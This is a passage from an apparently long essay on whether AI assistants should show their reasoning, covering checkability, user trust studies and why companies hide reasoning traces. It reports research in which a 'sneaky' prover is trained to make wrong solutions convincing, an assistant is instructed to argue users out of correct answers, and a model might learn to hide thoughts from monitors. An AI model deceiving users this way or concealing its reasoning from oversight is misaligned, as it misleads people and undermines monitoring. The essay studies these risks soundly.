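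| Medical judgement | Whether the argument makes sense | Any of the premises, or the weight given to each |

A user can check whether a quotation appears in its source in a minute, without expertise. This check reliably exposes an assistant that invents quotations, but not one that quotes the only trial in which a drug worked and ignores five in which it didn't. To discover the omission, the user would have to search the literature herself.

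A calculation can be quicker to check than a quotation, but judging whether it is the right calculation takes more knowledge than checking the arithmetic. Suppose an assistant says that a child who weighs 20 kilograms needs 100 milligrams of a drug, because the dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram. Any parent can confirm the multiplication without knowing whether the dose per kilogram is right. If the correct dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the child will get a third of what she needs.

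A medical judgement might combine symptoms, test results and the patient's history, none of which settles the question alone. Another doctor can say whether the judgement is reasonable, but the patient can do little more than look for contradictions. An account can be consistent and still distort the evidence, as Patil's surgeon shows. Unlike Davies's client, the patient can't even check how predictive the doctor's condition could be.

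### Training models to be checkable

Developers can try to make more answers checkable by training models to write solutions that a weaker reader can follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to grade-school maths problems. One model, the prover, earned rewards in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model, the verifier, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. The verifier trained on both kinds of solution to tell them apart, and the cycle repeated.

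Over several rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool. People also found the helpful solutions easier to follow when the small verifier did. But the same training made the flaws in the sneaky solutions subtler, and people became worse at judging those solutions.

Checkability also reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the helpful prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Researchers call this loss the "legibility tax". It can be worth accepting. Suppose the user gains 1 from acting on a right answer, loses c from acting on a wrong one, and gets nothing if she doesn't act. The more accurate model, whose answers she can't check, is worth 0.8 − 0.2c to her. If she could check the other model's solutions perfectly, she would act only on the right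 ones and get 0.6. She should then prefer the less accurate model whenever c is greater than 1, meaning that she loses more from acting on a wrong answer than she gains from acting on a right one. With an imperfect check, c would have to be higher.

Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They train one, the solver, only to get the right answer, and the other, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solution so that a verifier can check it. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. Ideally, the verifier accepts every translation of a right answer and rejects every argument for a wrong one. Kim and Lee prove that the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator and verifier meet this ideal. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained much like Kirchner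 and colleagues' prover got only 22.3%.

This method gives up faithfulness in order to provide support. The translator writes its explanation after the answer is fixed, and nothing requires it to describe how the solver reached that answer. If the check is good enough, this doesn't matter for the answer at hand. But Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people could follow the results. Both methods also need many problems with known answers to train the verifier. Such problems are plentiful in school maths but scarce for the medical judgements patients most need help with.

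### When an honest adviser can't explain

An adviser who gives a bare answer isn't always avoiding a check. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, argue that explanations can fail even when the adviser is honest, communicates perfectly and wants exactly what the client wants. In their model, the adviser has to connect the new idea to something the client already knows, but doesn't know in advance what that is, so it tries one concept after another, and each attempt takes time.

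If the adviser knows 300 concepts and the client shares 10 of them, finding a shared one takes about 27 attempts on average. With 30 shared concepts, it takes about 10. An adviser who doesn't know how many they share may stop much sooner. If every amount of overlap is equally likely, the first attempt has a 50% chance of success, but each failure makes a large overlap less likely. The chance falls to about 33% for the second attempt, 25% for the third, 20% for the fourth and 17% for the fifth. If the effort of each attempt equals 18% of the value of a successful explanation, both sides should give up after four failures, even though they may share many concepts.

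Truong and colleagues give the example of an engineer explaining a diagnostic AI to a doctor. The system combines the predictions of many simple models, which a doctor could easily understand as a set of second opinions. But the engineer may start with the mathematics, and the consultation may end before anyone thinks of the comparison. In the paper's model, this problem gets worse as the adviser learns more, because the concepts both sides share become harder to find among everything else the adviser knows. An expert's silence is therefore even weaker evidence that he fears for his reputation.

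The paper's title claims too much, though. The model shows that explaining may not be worth the time, but it doesn't show that trust is the only alternative. An AI can produce many explanations with little effort, and it can ask the user what she already knows, which the model doesn't allow. The model's client accepts any chain of reasoning that starts from something familiar, so she gains understanding without checking anything. Checking is also possible without understanding, as with the Riemann proof, because a computer can verify a proof that no reader has time to follow. Truong and colleagues themselves recommend independent verification, and point out that people trust calculators because of their record, not their ability to explain their answers.

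### Which justifications expose competence?

A justification can help a user spot a poor adviser only if it is harder to produce for a wrong answer than for a right one. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right. If 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come with a plausible argument, seeing one raises that chance to only 53%. If 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones pass a check of their sources and arithmetic, passing raises it to 83%. A valid machine-checked proof raises it to nearly 100%, provided the formal statement correctly expresses the answer.

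By this standard, a fluent argument or a confident reasoning trace mostly just appears to show how competent the adviser is, because a language model can write one for almost any answer and the user can't tell whether it reflects how the model reached that answer. A flaw that the user finds is still informative. Quotations and calculations do show how competent the adviser is, but only in the parts the user can check.

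Even from a proof, a user learns less about the adviser than about the answer. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine of the 87 geometry problems that Khaitan and colleagues gave it. A user who saw only the nine valid proofs could rightly accept those results, but might badly overestimate the model's chances on the next problem unless she also knew about the 78 failures.

Easy checks can also restore the unravelling that breaks down in Davies's model, where only the outcome tests a condition. An assistant that has a checkable proof or a genuine source can show at once that part of its answer is sound, so users have more reason to be suspicious when it offers neither. They have less reason to be suspicious of a medical judgement given without reasons, because the assistant could have added a persuasive argument whether or not the judgement was right.

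## What do users learn about an AI's reliability, and what is it worth?

A user who sees an assistant's advice fail, or finds a flaw in its reasoning, learns something about how far to trust it next time. That knowledge is useful to her only if it changes what she does. Suppose the doctor's patient, again with σ = 0.2 and an even chance that the doctor is competent, faces a second decision. She could also make this one alone, and would get it right 65% of the time. The doctor states his condition both times. The calculation below extends Davies's model and is not in the paper.

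If she never finds out how the first decision turned out, she has no reason to change her opinion of him. She follows his advice again, since 70% is better than 65%, and is right 70% of the time. If she does find out, her second decision depends on the outcome of the first.

| First advice | How often | Chance his next advice is right | What she does | Chance she is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved right | 70% | 75.7% | Follows him again | 75.7% |
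| Proved wrong | 30% | 56.7% | Decides alone | 65% |

On average she is now right 72.5% of the time. The whole gain of 2.5 points comes from the second row, because after a success she does what she would have done anyway. After a failure, which happens in 30% of cases, she is right 65% of the time instead of 56.7%, an improvement of 8.3 points. These are also the cases in which the doctor loses her, so evidence about his competence helps her only if it sometimes makes her leave.

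The event can matter much more to him than to her. If a right decision is worth $100 to her, the lesson is worth $2.50 to her. If an insurer pays him $20 for each consultation, the lesson costs him $6 on average.

Learning about the doctor's reliability helps a patient most when her alternative is nearly as good as he is. If the alternative is right 70% of the time, she gains 4 points. With the 60% alternative from the earlier example, she gains only 1 point. Below 56.7% she gains nothing, because she would stay with the doctor even after he failed.

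One failure is also weak evidence, because one in six of the doctors she would drop after it is competent. If she could watch ten pieces of advice before choosing, she would be right 76.2% of the time, close to the 77.5% she would manage if she knew whether the doctor was competent.

She could learn sooner from an explanation than from an outcome. If she spots mistakes as well as the patient in the earlier example did, she reaches the same two beliefs before she acts. She then gains 2.5 points on the first decision as well, provided she could also have made that one alone.

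### Judging an AI as if it were a person

Unlike this patient, who knows exactly how much a failure should count, users of AI have to guess, and they seem to do so by judging the AI as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". Someone who fails at simple arithmetic is probably hopeless at calculus, so failure on an easy task is strong evidence about a person's ability. It may be weak evidence about an AI's ability, because an AI can find different things difficult.

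Their laboratory tasks used 414 maths problems from international school tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got just over 82% of them right, and did about as well on problems people found hard as on those they found easy. The 911 participants who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

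About 800 people saw ChatGPT succeed or fail at one problem and revised their estimate of its chances on another. Going by the paper's regressions, a success on a typical hard problem raised their estimate about 13 points more than a success on a typical easy one. A failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Participants who judged other people instead of ChatGPT showed the same pattern, which is reasonable when judging people.

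Projection can lead to bad decisions about when to use an AI. In another experiment, participants delegated 60 problems one at a time to an AI or a random person and saw each result. They then chose who should solve a final set. The AI was right on 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people were right on 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones. The best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. This would get 72% right overall, compared with 66% for using the AI on every problem.

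Of the 59 participants who were introduced to the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, 34% handed it every problem, compared with 15% of the 58 who were introduced to it as a "black box". An earlier sample of 309 people showed the same difference, but the black-box presentation didn't lead more of them to the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux attribute this to participants misjudging which problems people found hard. The second sample, in which the problems were labelled by school level, is small.

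The field experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey picks its answers from a set that people have vetted, so it rarely gives bad advice, but it can answer the wrong question. If a user asks for the best brand of car seat, it might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person is more likely to make the first mistake.

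Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. The two useless answers shown to 451 participants were misunderstandings that other parents had rated as fairly reasonable. The remaining 454 participants saw stranger failures that parents had rated as just as useless as the reasonable ones.

Participants' estimate of Dewey's accuracy fell 80% further after the strange failures than after the reasonable ones, and their trust fell 75% further. After the strange failures, they were also 9.4 percentage points less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, and 2.1 points less likely to use the chatbot in the next three weeks. The 2.1-point figure is less certain because few people in either group used the chatbot in that time.

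Whether these users made a mistake depends on an argument about how Dewey works. The researchers found that the two kinds of failure were equally useless, but did not test whether they were equally informative. They argue that Dewey always picks the stored answer closest to the question by its own measure of similarity, so how odd the answer looks to a person shouldn't matter. That is reasonable for a matching system, but a strange error from a language model that composes its answers might sometimes be a sign of trouble.

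Neither the laboratory tasks nor the field experiment varied the reasoning people saw, so we can only infer how projection affects people who read it. Reasoning can reveal strange errors behind good answers. The assistant that placed Miami in California before reaching a correct answer made a mistake few adults would make, and a reader who projects would probably rate it much lower on everything else. When a bad answer follows familiar, human-sounding steps, the failure may look like one any sensible person could have made. If so, users would learn more about how human an assistant seems than about how reliable it is, and a developer could protect its reputation by removing the odd steps and leaving the ordinary wrong ones.

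Showing reasoning might even increase projection. Dreyfuss and Raux list a name, a voice and the ability to explain among the traits that lead people to treat machines like other people. An experiment could test this by giving users the same answers with and without reasoning, then asking them to predict how well the assistant would do on easy and hard problems.

Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's answers across 79 kinds of task, and found that they did so in predictable ways. When mistakes were costly, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. People may trust a more accurate model on questions it still gets wrong, but avoid relying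 on one that is visibly poor.

### Learning needs answers

Even a user who knew how to interpret failures would have to notice them first. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* varied how easy that was. Participants answered questions on physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. The assistant was right about all of the first four questions in some groups and wrong about all four in others. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, and others never did.

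The third experiment assigned all of these conditions at random to 420 students. For half of them, it also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint that stated an answer and gave no argument. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with, on average, 95% confidence. The table shows how many students gave up that answer.

| What students received | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
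|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with correct answers afterwards | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without them | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with correct answers afterwards | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, without them | 19% | 16% |

Students who saw the correct answers learned quickly, with a large difference after just four results. Those who didn't see them learned nothing detectable about which assistant they had, since the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, assistants with perfect, mixed and hopeless records all persuaded 88–90% of people on questions they were unsure about.

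The assistant was more persuasive in every row when it argued for its answer, and here that answer was always wrong. Its arguments didn't clearly help or hinder users' learning. The gap between good and bad records was wider for conversations than for hints, but the difference wasn't statistically significant on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Users therefore seem to learn from the track record of an assistant that gives only bare answers, as long as they find out which answers were right.

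These students had sensibly learned to trust an assistant that had been right four times out of four, and 67% of them then let it talk them out of a correct answer. Even a long record of correct answers does not protect a user from an assistant's next mistake, but checking the argument for each new answer might.

The last experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants weren't told which they had, though 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, they deferred to GPT-5 83% of the time and to a person 50% of the time. By the final question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. So, unlike Davies's expert, who starts with whatever trust he deserves, an AI may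 start with more trust than a person and lose more of it when people can see its errors.

Participants also had trouble telling why an assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, people whose assistant was wrong every time rated accidental error and deliberate misleading as almost equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for false answers. This may mislead people more effectively than ordinary mistakes do, so the exact rates may not apply to everyday use. Everyday users probably still need feedback, because someone who asks about something she doesn't know will have trouble spotting an ordinary mistake too.

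### How far beliefs move

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) has the clearest measurements of how quickly people learn how reliable an AI is. In the study, 240 people each made 30 decisions, ten on grammar, ten on travel plans and ten on questions about pictures. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to a simulated AI. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. On average, their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given how firmly each person had held the starting belief.

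The average combines two very different kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a second analysis of the same data, found that 67.3% of the estimates didn't change at all after an outcome. Those that did change moved at about 95% of the Bayesian rate. The second figure overstates how well people learned because it leaves out the unchanged estimates, and the researchers warn against reading it as a sign of near-perfect learning. In some of the unchanged cases, people may have shifted their beliefs slightly but not bothered to report it.

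The distinction matters for the patient with the 65% alternative. Suppose every patient who sees a failure lowers her belief in the doctor half as much as she should, from 0.5 to 0.33 instead of 0.17. She then expects his next advice to be right 63.3% of the time, which is still below 65%, so she leaves and loses nothing by responding too little. Now suppose a third of patients respond fully and the rest don't respond at all. Only a third of those who see a failure leave, so the average gain falls from 2.5 points to about 0.8, and the doctor loses 10% of his patients instead of 30%. In a rough average, patients would look equally slow to respond in both cases.

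Real failures might lead more than a third of users to change their estimates of an AI's reliability, since the gap between outcome and expectation helped predict whether participants changed theirs. But participants saw the correct answer every time and had to state a new estimate, and ordinary users seldom do either.

Participants handed more decisions to the AI when they thought it was accurate, and fewer when they felt confident in themselves. So a provider has reason to care about users' estimates of the AI's accuracy, even when those estimates are wrong.

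### When an early mistake costs more

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't affect the final belief. Three successes and a failure, in any order, leave the patient 54% sure that her doctor is competent. But the order affects how much evidence she sees. If the failure comes fourth, she thinks his next advice has a 71.5% chance of being right, and she stays. If it comes first, she leaves at once and never sees the three successes. An early mistake can therefore do lasting damage to a competent adviser even when the client reasons perfectly.

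In Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, too, a firm that has a low opinion of an AI and doesn't use it sees nothing that could correct that opinion. Not using the AI is therefore always a stable outcome, however good the AI is.

People may also give first impressions too much weight. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), users saw the same kind of system make its mistakes either early or late. Those who knew the subject and saw the mistakes first started with low trust, which rose only slightly when the system improved. Just 8 of 27 described even a slight increase. Those who saw the correct answers first lowered their trust more when the mistakes came. The order had no such effect on people without background knowledge, presumably because they couldn't recognise the mistakes.

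Displayed reasoning could make this worse for a developer, because an expert may find an error in the reasoning behind the first answer she sees, even if that answer is right. A novice would miss the error and keep using the assistant, so the users best able to judge it may be the first to stop watching it.

Experience over months is harder to study, and the evidence is limited. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed participants through three waves and suggests that they grew more willing to rely on AI for complex technical tasks, possibly beyond their ability to check its answers. This fits the experiments without feedback, in which trust began high and repeated use did not lower it. But the study relies largely on self-reports, which can't show how often participants followed wrong answers.

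### From one task to another

A doctor usually advises on medicine, but the same AI assistant corrects essays, plans holidays and explains contracts. What a user learns about its reliability from an essay may mislead her about a contract.

In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, a simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and participants met the tasks in random order. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next about 3 to 4 points higher. At that rate, someone who finished the picture questions believing the AI was right 80% of the time would start travel about 12 to 16 points higher than someone who finished grammar believing it was right 40% of the time, although the AI was equally accurate on travel for both.

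The paper treats any such carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. If some assistants are better than others at most things, success at one task is evidence about the next, and a sensible user would carry over part of her opinion. How much depends on how closely an AI's abilities are correlated, which participants had no way of knowing. Some of the link may also come from people who are optimistic about AI in every task. The random order helps to rule out optimism as the whole explanation, because the AI's real accuracy in one task also predicted the opening estimate in the next when the analysis left out participants' stated beliefs.

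Biswas and colleagues describe an earlier study by Richardson and co-authors in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. By contrast, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues found in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* that a short conversation with a chatbot didn't change sentiments about AI in general. Their experiment involved 220 people in April 2023, when many had little or no experience of chatbots.

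Carry-over makes visible failures more damaging for the developer of a general assistant. A user who sees the assistant reason poorly about grammar may stop asking it about travel too. Carry-over also gives the developer a reason to show reasoning only where the assistant is strong, so that users will also trust it where it is weak. None of these experiments tests that strategy, which would fail with users who noticed the pattern.

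### Who does the checking?

Users of the same assistant can learn from each other's results because its competence affects them all. Suppose many users each see one piece of advice succeed or fail, with the doctor's numbers and a 65% alternative. If they don't share what they saw, 10% of them leave a competent assistant and 50% leave an incompetent one. If they pool hundreds of results, they can be almost certain which kind they have. They then all stay with a competent assistant or all leave an incompetent one, and their accuracy on the next decision rises from 72.5% to 77.5%. This too is an extension of Davies's model. It implies that the developer of a competent assistant gains when users share their results, even though it loses users when each judges by a single failure.

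Each user has too little reason to check whether the AI's advice was right. Suppose checking one piece of advice costs a user 5% of the value of a right decision. If knowing the result is worth only 2.5% to her, she won't check. But if she could share the result with 1,000 other users, it would be worth 25 right decisions to them in total. Users who leave after an early failure, or who have stopped checking, teach the others nothing. In the experiment with links to sources, most participants never clicked one.

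The errors users tell each other about may be a poor sample of the errors an AI makes. People are more likely to share a ridiculous error than a dull one, and the parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's study drew the strongest conclusions from ridiculous errors. Someone who judges an assistant by the screenshots she is sent could come to distrust a reliable one, and not hear about ordinary-looking mistakes in dosage or dates. This is an inference from how individuals reacted, and a study of what users share could test it.

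Other people's opinions of an AI can also be out of date. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, in *Revisiting Rogers’ Paradox in the context of human–AI interaction*, revisit a puzzle that Alan Rogers found in simulations of a changing world, where agents could either learn for themselves or copy others. Copying was easier than learning, yet it left the population no better off on average. It worked well while most agents were still learning for themselves, so more of them copied, until much of what they copied was out of date. AI assistants change with every new version, so a user who trusts one because her colleagues do may be relying on checks that somebody made on an earlier version.

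## What do assistants show by default, and when is a bare answer the right default?

In May 2026, Palod and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users what looks like a summary of their assistants' reasoning, not the trace itself. ChatGPT typically puts its summary in a panel that users can open or ignore, according to Fernandes and colleagues.

Businesses that build products on these models often see less unless they ask for more. They reach the models through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. The table comes from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for such customers, and similar guides by OpenAI and Google. The last row follows a convention that OpenAI recommends in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

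| Models | What a business customer gets by default | What it can switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 5 and later | No reasoning | A summary |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | A summary, if the model reasons before answering | Nothing more |
| OpenAI's hosted models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | No reasoning | A summary, sometimes only after OpenAI has verified the customer's organisation |
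| Google's Gemini 3 series | No reasoning | A summary |
| gpt-oss, which anyone can download from OpenAI | The full trace | Not needed |

Anthropic used to return a summary of the model's reasoning by default and now returns an empty field. It says the main benefit is that the answer starts to appear sooner. Customers save no money, because they pay for the full reasoning even if they see none of it. If they switch summaries on, a different model writes them. Some of Anthropic's newest models may also refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. A bank that wanted to judge the model behind its chatbot by its reasoning would have to change a setting, and would then see only what the summarising model had kept.

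An answer need not be bare when the trace is hidden, because the assistant can still give reasons in the answer and the user can ask for them. But the user loses a record that might contain something the answer leaves out.

### How the companies came to hide it

When OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, it hid their reasoning trace. ChatGPT users saw a summary, and business customers paid for reasoning they couldn't see. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the trace for problems such as attempts to manipulate the user. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so it would not train the trace to follow company policy or please users. But an untrained trace might contain things OpenAI didn't want users to see.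 Willison, who builds software with these models, wrote that the decision felt like "a big step backwards".

*Reasoning in High Gear*, an early 2025 article on OpenAI's o3-mini, names three competing models that showed their reasoning: DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. That February, OpenAI gave o3-mini's users fuller summaries of its reasoning. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, the company said users had told it that understanding the reasoning helped them make decisions and trust the answers. OpenAI still hid the trace itself because it was "hard to understand", and used an extra processing step to remove unsafe content and simplify complex ideas. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave another reason on Reddit, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought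 Process Behind Responses*: "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". Distillation means training one model on the output of another.

Later the same month, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and let users see its reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) said that this would help users understand and check answers, and that the company's researchers had looked for deception by using contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers. It also warned that wrong or half-formed thoughts might frustrate users, that the trace might not be faithful to the model's actual reasoning, and that attackers could study it to get round the model's safeguards. More speculatively, a model that learned in training that its thoughts would be shown might learn to hide some of them. Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and promised to reconsider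 it for later models, which now return only summaries.

In 2025, Google removed reasoning traces from AI Studio, its site for trying out models, after it had already removed them from its API. In *Massive Regression*, a complaint thread on its developer forum, Google replied that very few people read the reasoning in the Gemini app, so summaries made a better product. VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* attributes the reply to Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind. Kilpatrick accepted that software developers had good uses for the full trace, and expected that access to it might become essential as models did more of their work while reasoning.

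### Are the companies protecting their reputations?

None of these companies said that it hides reasoning because users would think less of its model. This is weak evidence against that motive, since a company that had it would be unlikely to say so. It is more useful to ask how much of the secrecy each stated reason can explain.

| Stated reason | Given by | Does it explain refusing people who ask for the trace? |
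|---|---|---|
| Rivals could train on it | OpenAI | Yes |
| The company wants to monitor a trace it hasn't polished | OpenAI | Yes, if showing the trace would create pressure to polish it |
| Some people would misuse it | Anthropic | Yes |
| Few people read it, or it is hard to understand | Google, OpenAI | No, because the company could put it in a closed panel |
| The answer appears sooner without it | Anthropic | No, because a customer could choose to wait |

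A company that fears copying has most reason to hide its model's best reasoning, whereas one worried about its reputation would want to hide the worst. All three companies withhold good and bad traces alike, which fits a fear of copying better. Concern for reputation could still play a part, because showing only the good traces would make users suspicious of the missing ones. OpenAI's identity check for summaries also fits a fear of copying or misuse, since knowing who a customer is could help to catch a rival but wouldn't change what an honest customer concluded from a mistake in the model's reasoning.

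The monitoring argument comes closest to career concerns. OpenAI expected some of an untrained model's writing to be unfit for users. If it showed users that writing anyway, it would have a reason to train the trace to look better, which could hide problems, as Google's accidental penalty did with Gemini 4 Argon. The argument therefore relies on visible reasoning affecting how people see the company, but its purpose is to protect the monitor.

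Companies could have a reputational motive for summarising reasoning that their stated reasons don't mention. OpenAI's extra step simplifies the reasoning, and Anthropic's summaries keep its "key ideas". Either process could remove hesitations and false starts that make a model look less able. To test this, researchers could run a company's summariser on the reasoning of a model whose trace is public, then count how many expressed doubts remain for right and for wrong answers.

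The order of events fits the earlier prediction that a leader has a stronger incentive than a challenger to hide its reasoning. OpenAI hid the traces of its first reasoning models, challengers showed theirs, and OpenAI revealed more after DeepSeek-R1 appeared. Google and Anthropic showed traces at first but later withdrew them. When Google withdrew its traces, VentureBeat described businesses as choosing between a top-performing but opaque model and a more transparent one.

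But fear of copying predicts the same order, because the leader has the most worth copying. It also better explains why three competitors are all withholding their traces in 2026. They can't all be far enough ahead of each other to do so safely, and if reputation were the main concern, a company that had fallen behind should have started showing its reasoning again. The traces of downloadable models such as gpt-oss don't help decide between the explanations, since anyone who runs such a model can read everything it generates.

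One observable difference between the motives is that a company afraid only of copying would have no reason to hide how often its model is wrong, because rivals can't train a model on an error rate.

### What the companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document that sets out how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to being open about the rules that shape its models, mainly by publishing the document itself. A user who knows those rules still doesn't know why the assistant recommended a particular drug. OpenAI encourages businesses that use its API to follow its transparency principles but doesn't require them to, on the grounds that people can always use OpenAI's own products instead. That alternative is little help to the bank's customer, who may not know whose model she is talking to.

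OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also states the company's intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. If OpenAI keeps to this, an answer should include a justification whenever the user is better off with one, regardless of how it affects her opinion of the model. But the commitment concerns answers, and whether to show a trace is a product decision. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to the *Model Spec* added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

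In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic accepts that people can sensibly rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia without checking what they are told, provided that the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. By that standard, a bare answer is acceptable from an assistant with a good record that users know about. A long explanation would not meet the standard if it made people trust good and bad answers equally.

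Anthropic tells Claude that it may be manipulating someone if it is trying to influence them in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that they would be upset to discover. A justification that served only to make an answer more convincing would probably fail this test. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, so Claude can't assume a bare answer is safe.

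Anthropic suggested a compromise in a footnote to its announcement of Claude 3.7. The model would not reveal its reasoning trace by default, but would answer truthfully when asked about it, and might refuse some requests. The company has since adopted the default hiding and the refusals. A business customer who wants to know what a model was thinking has to rely on the summary.

### Four defaults and three questions

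A company has to choose what its assistant does when the user hasn't said whether she wants reasons. It could have the assistant give bare answers and explain on request, always add a short justification, always argue both sides, or choose among these based on the stakes and how easily the user can check the answer.

Suppose one user asks how many kilometres are in five miles. Another, who takes a blood-pressure tablet, asks whether she can also take a common painkiller. The combination is safe for most people, but can harm the kidneys of those who also take a water tablet. A third, who has interviewed Ann and Ben, asks which of them to hire. The assistant has seen only their CVs.

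| Default | Conversion | Painkiller | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer, reasons on request | 8 km. | Yes, you can. | Hire Ann. |
| Short justification | 8 km, because a mile is about 1.6 km. | Yes, because the two drugs rarely interact. | Hire Ann, because she has the better degree. |
| Both sides | 8 km, but 9.3 km if you mean nautical miles. | Yes for most people, but it can harm the kidneys of some. | Ann has the better degree, but Ben has managed a team. |
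| Depends on stakes and checking | 8 km. | Yes, unless you also take a water tablet. A pharmacist can check your list of medicines. | Hire Ann, unless Ben did much better at interview. |

For the conversion, the bare answer is best. Suppose the user is planning a run, a mistake would cost her the equivalent of $1, and the assistant gets one such question in 1,000 wrong. A line of arithmetic that exposed every mistake would save her a tenth of a cent on average, but if her time is worth $20 an hour, spending five seconds reading it would cost her nearly three cents. She can also check the figure elsewhere quickly. If she were instead working out a ship's fuel and a mistake would cost $10,000, the same line of arithmetic would be worth up to $10.

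Giving reasons only on request works badly for the painkiller question. If 50 of every 1,000 people who ask it take a water tablet, and one user in ten asks for reasons, only five of the 50 will learn that the answer is wrong for them. The short justification is no better, because it is true and reassuring but doesn't mention water tablets. Arguing both sides brings up the risk to the kidneys, but unless the assistant says who is at risk, it gives the other 950 people a reason to worry. If the assistant says that the answer doesn't apply to people who take water tablets, it helps the 50 and reassures the rest.

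In Palod and colleagues' experiment, arguments on both sides helped most when people weren't confident that they could solve the problem themselves, while traces and summaries seemed to help most when people already knew the problem. This suggests different defaults for patients and pharmacists, although splitting groups of 25 leaves few people in each part. The AI was also wrong half the time. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, a user who accepted every answer would be right more often than one who judged answers as Palod's participants did, whichever explanation they saw. People who knew their assistant was that reliable would presumably accept more of its answers, so we can't tell from this experiment which default suits a good assistant.

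For the hiring question, a short justification may do harm. Seeing the AI's reasoning led Chen and colleagues' participants to give their own knowledge too little weight. A bare answer avoids this, but it doesn't help the user combine what she learned at interview with what the assistant found in the CVs. The assistant can help by stating how much better one candidate must interview to overtake the other, which it can work out without knowing either interview score. Suppose education and experience each count for 30% of the decision and the interview for 40%, and Ann is two points ahead on education and level with Ben on experience. She is then 0.6 points ahead before the interviews are counted, so Ben should get the job if his interview score is more than 1.5 points higher than hers.

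Chen and colleagues didn't test advice in this form, so it may not work as well as the arithmetic suggests. Asking the user for her own view first, as Fernandes and colleagues recommend more generally, probably won't be enough, because Chen and colleagues' participants had already made a decision before they saw the AI's. The assistant could instead ask what happened at the interviews before recommending anyone. Some users will also need reasons whether or not the reasons improve the decision. A manager, for example, may have to justify it to her colleagues or to Ben.

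The rule that depends on stakes and checking does best in all three cases, partly because it gives the same bare answer as the simplest default when little is at stake. The main difficulty is judging the stakes. The assistant can't tell from "five miles" whether the user is planning a run or loading fuel. When it is unsure, it can add one line, which takes a user seconds to read, or ask what the figure is for.

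The company could also misuse such a rule by showing reasons only where its model reasons well. To prevent this, the rule should depend only on the question and what the user can check, not on how good the reasoning looks.

### If hardly anyone reads the reasons

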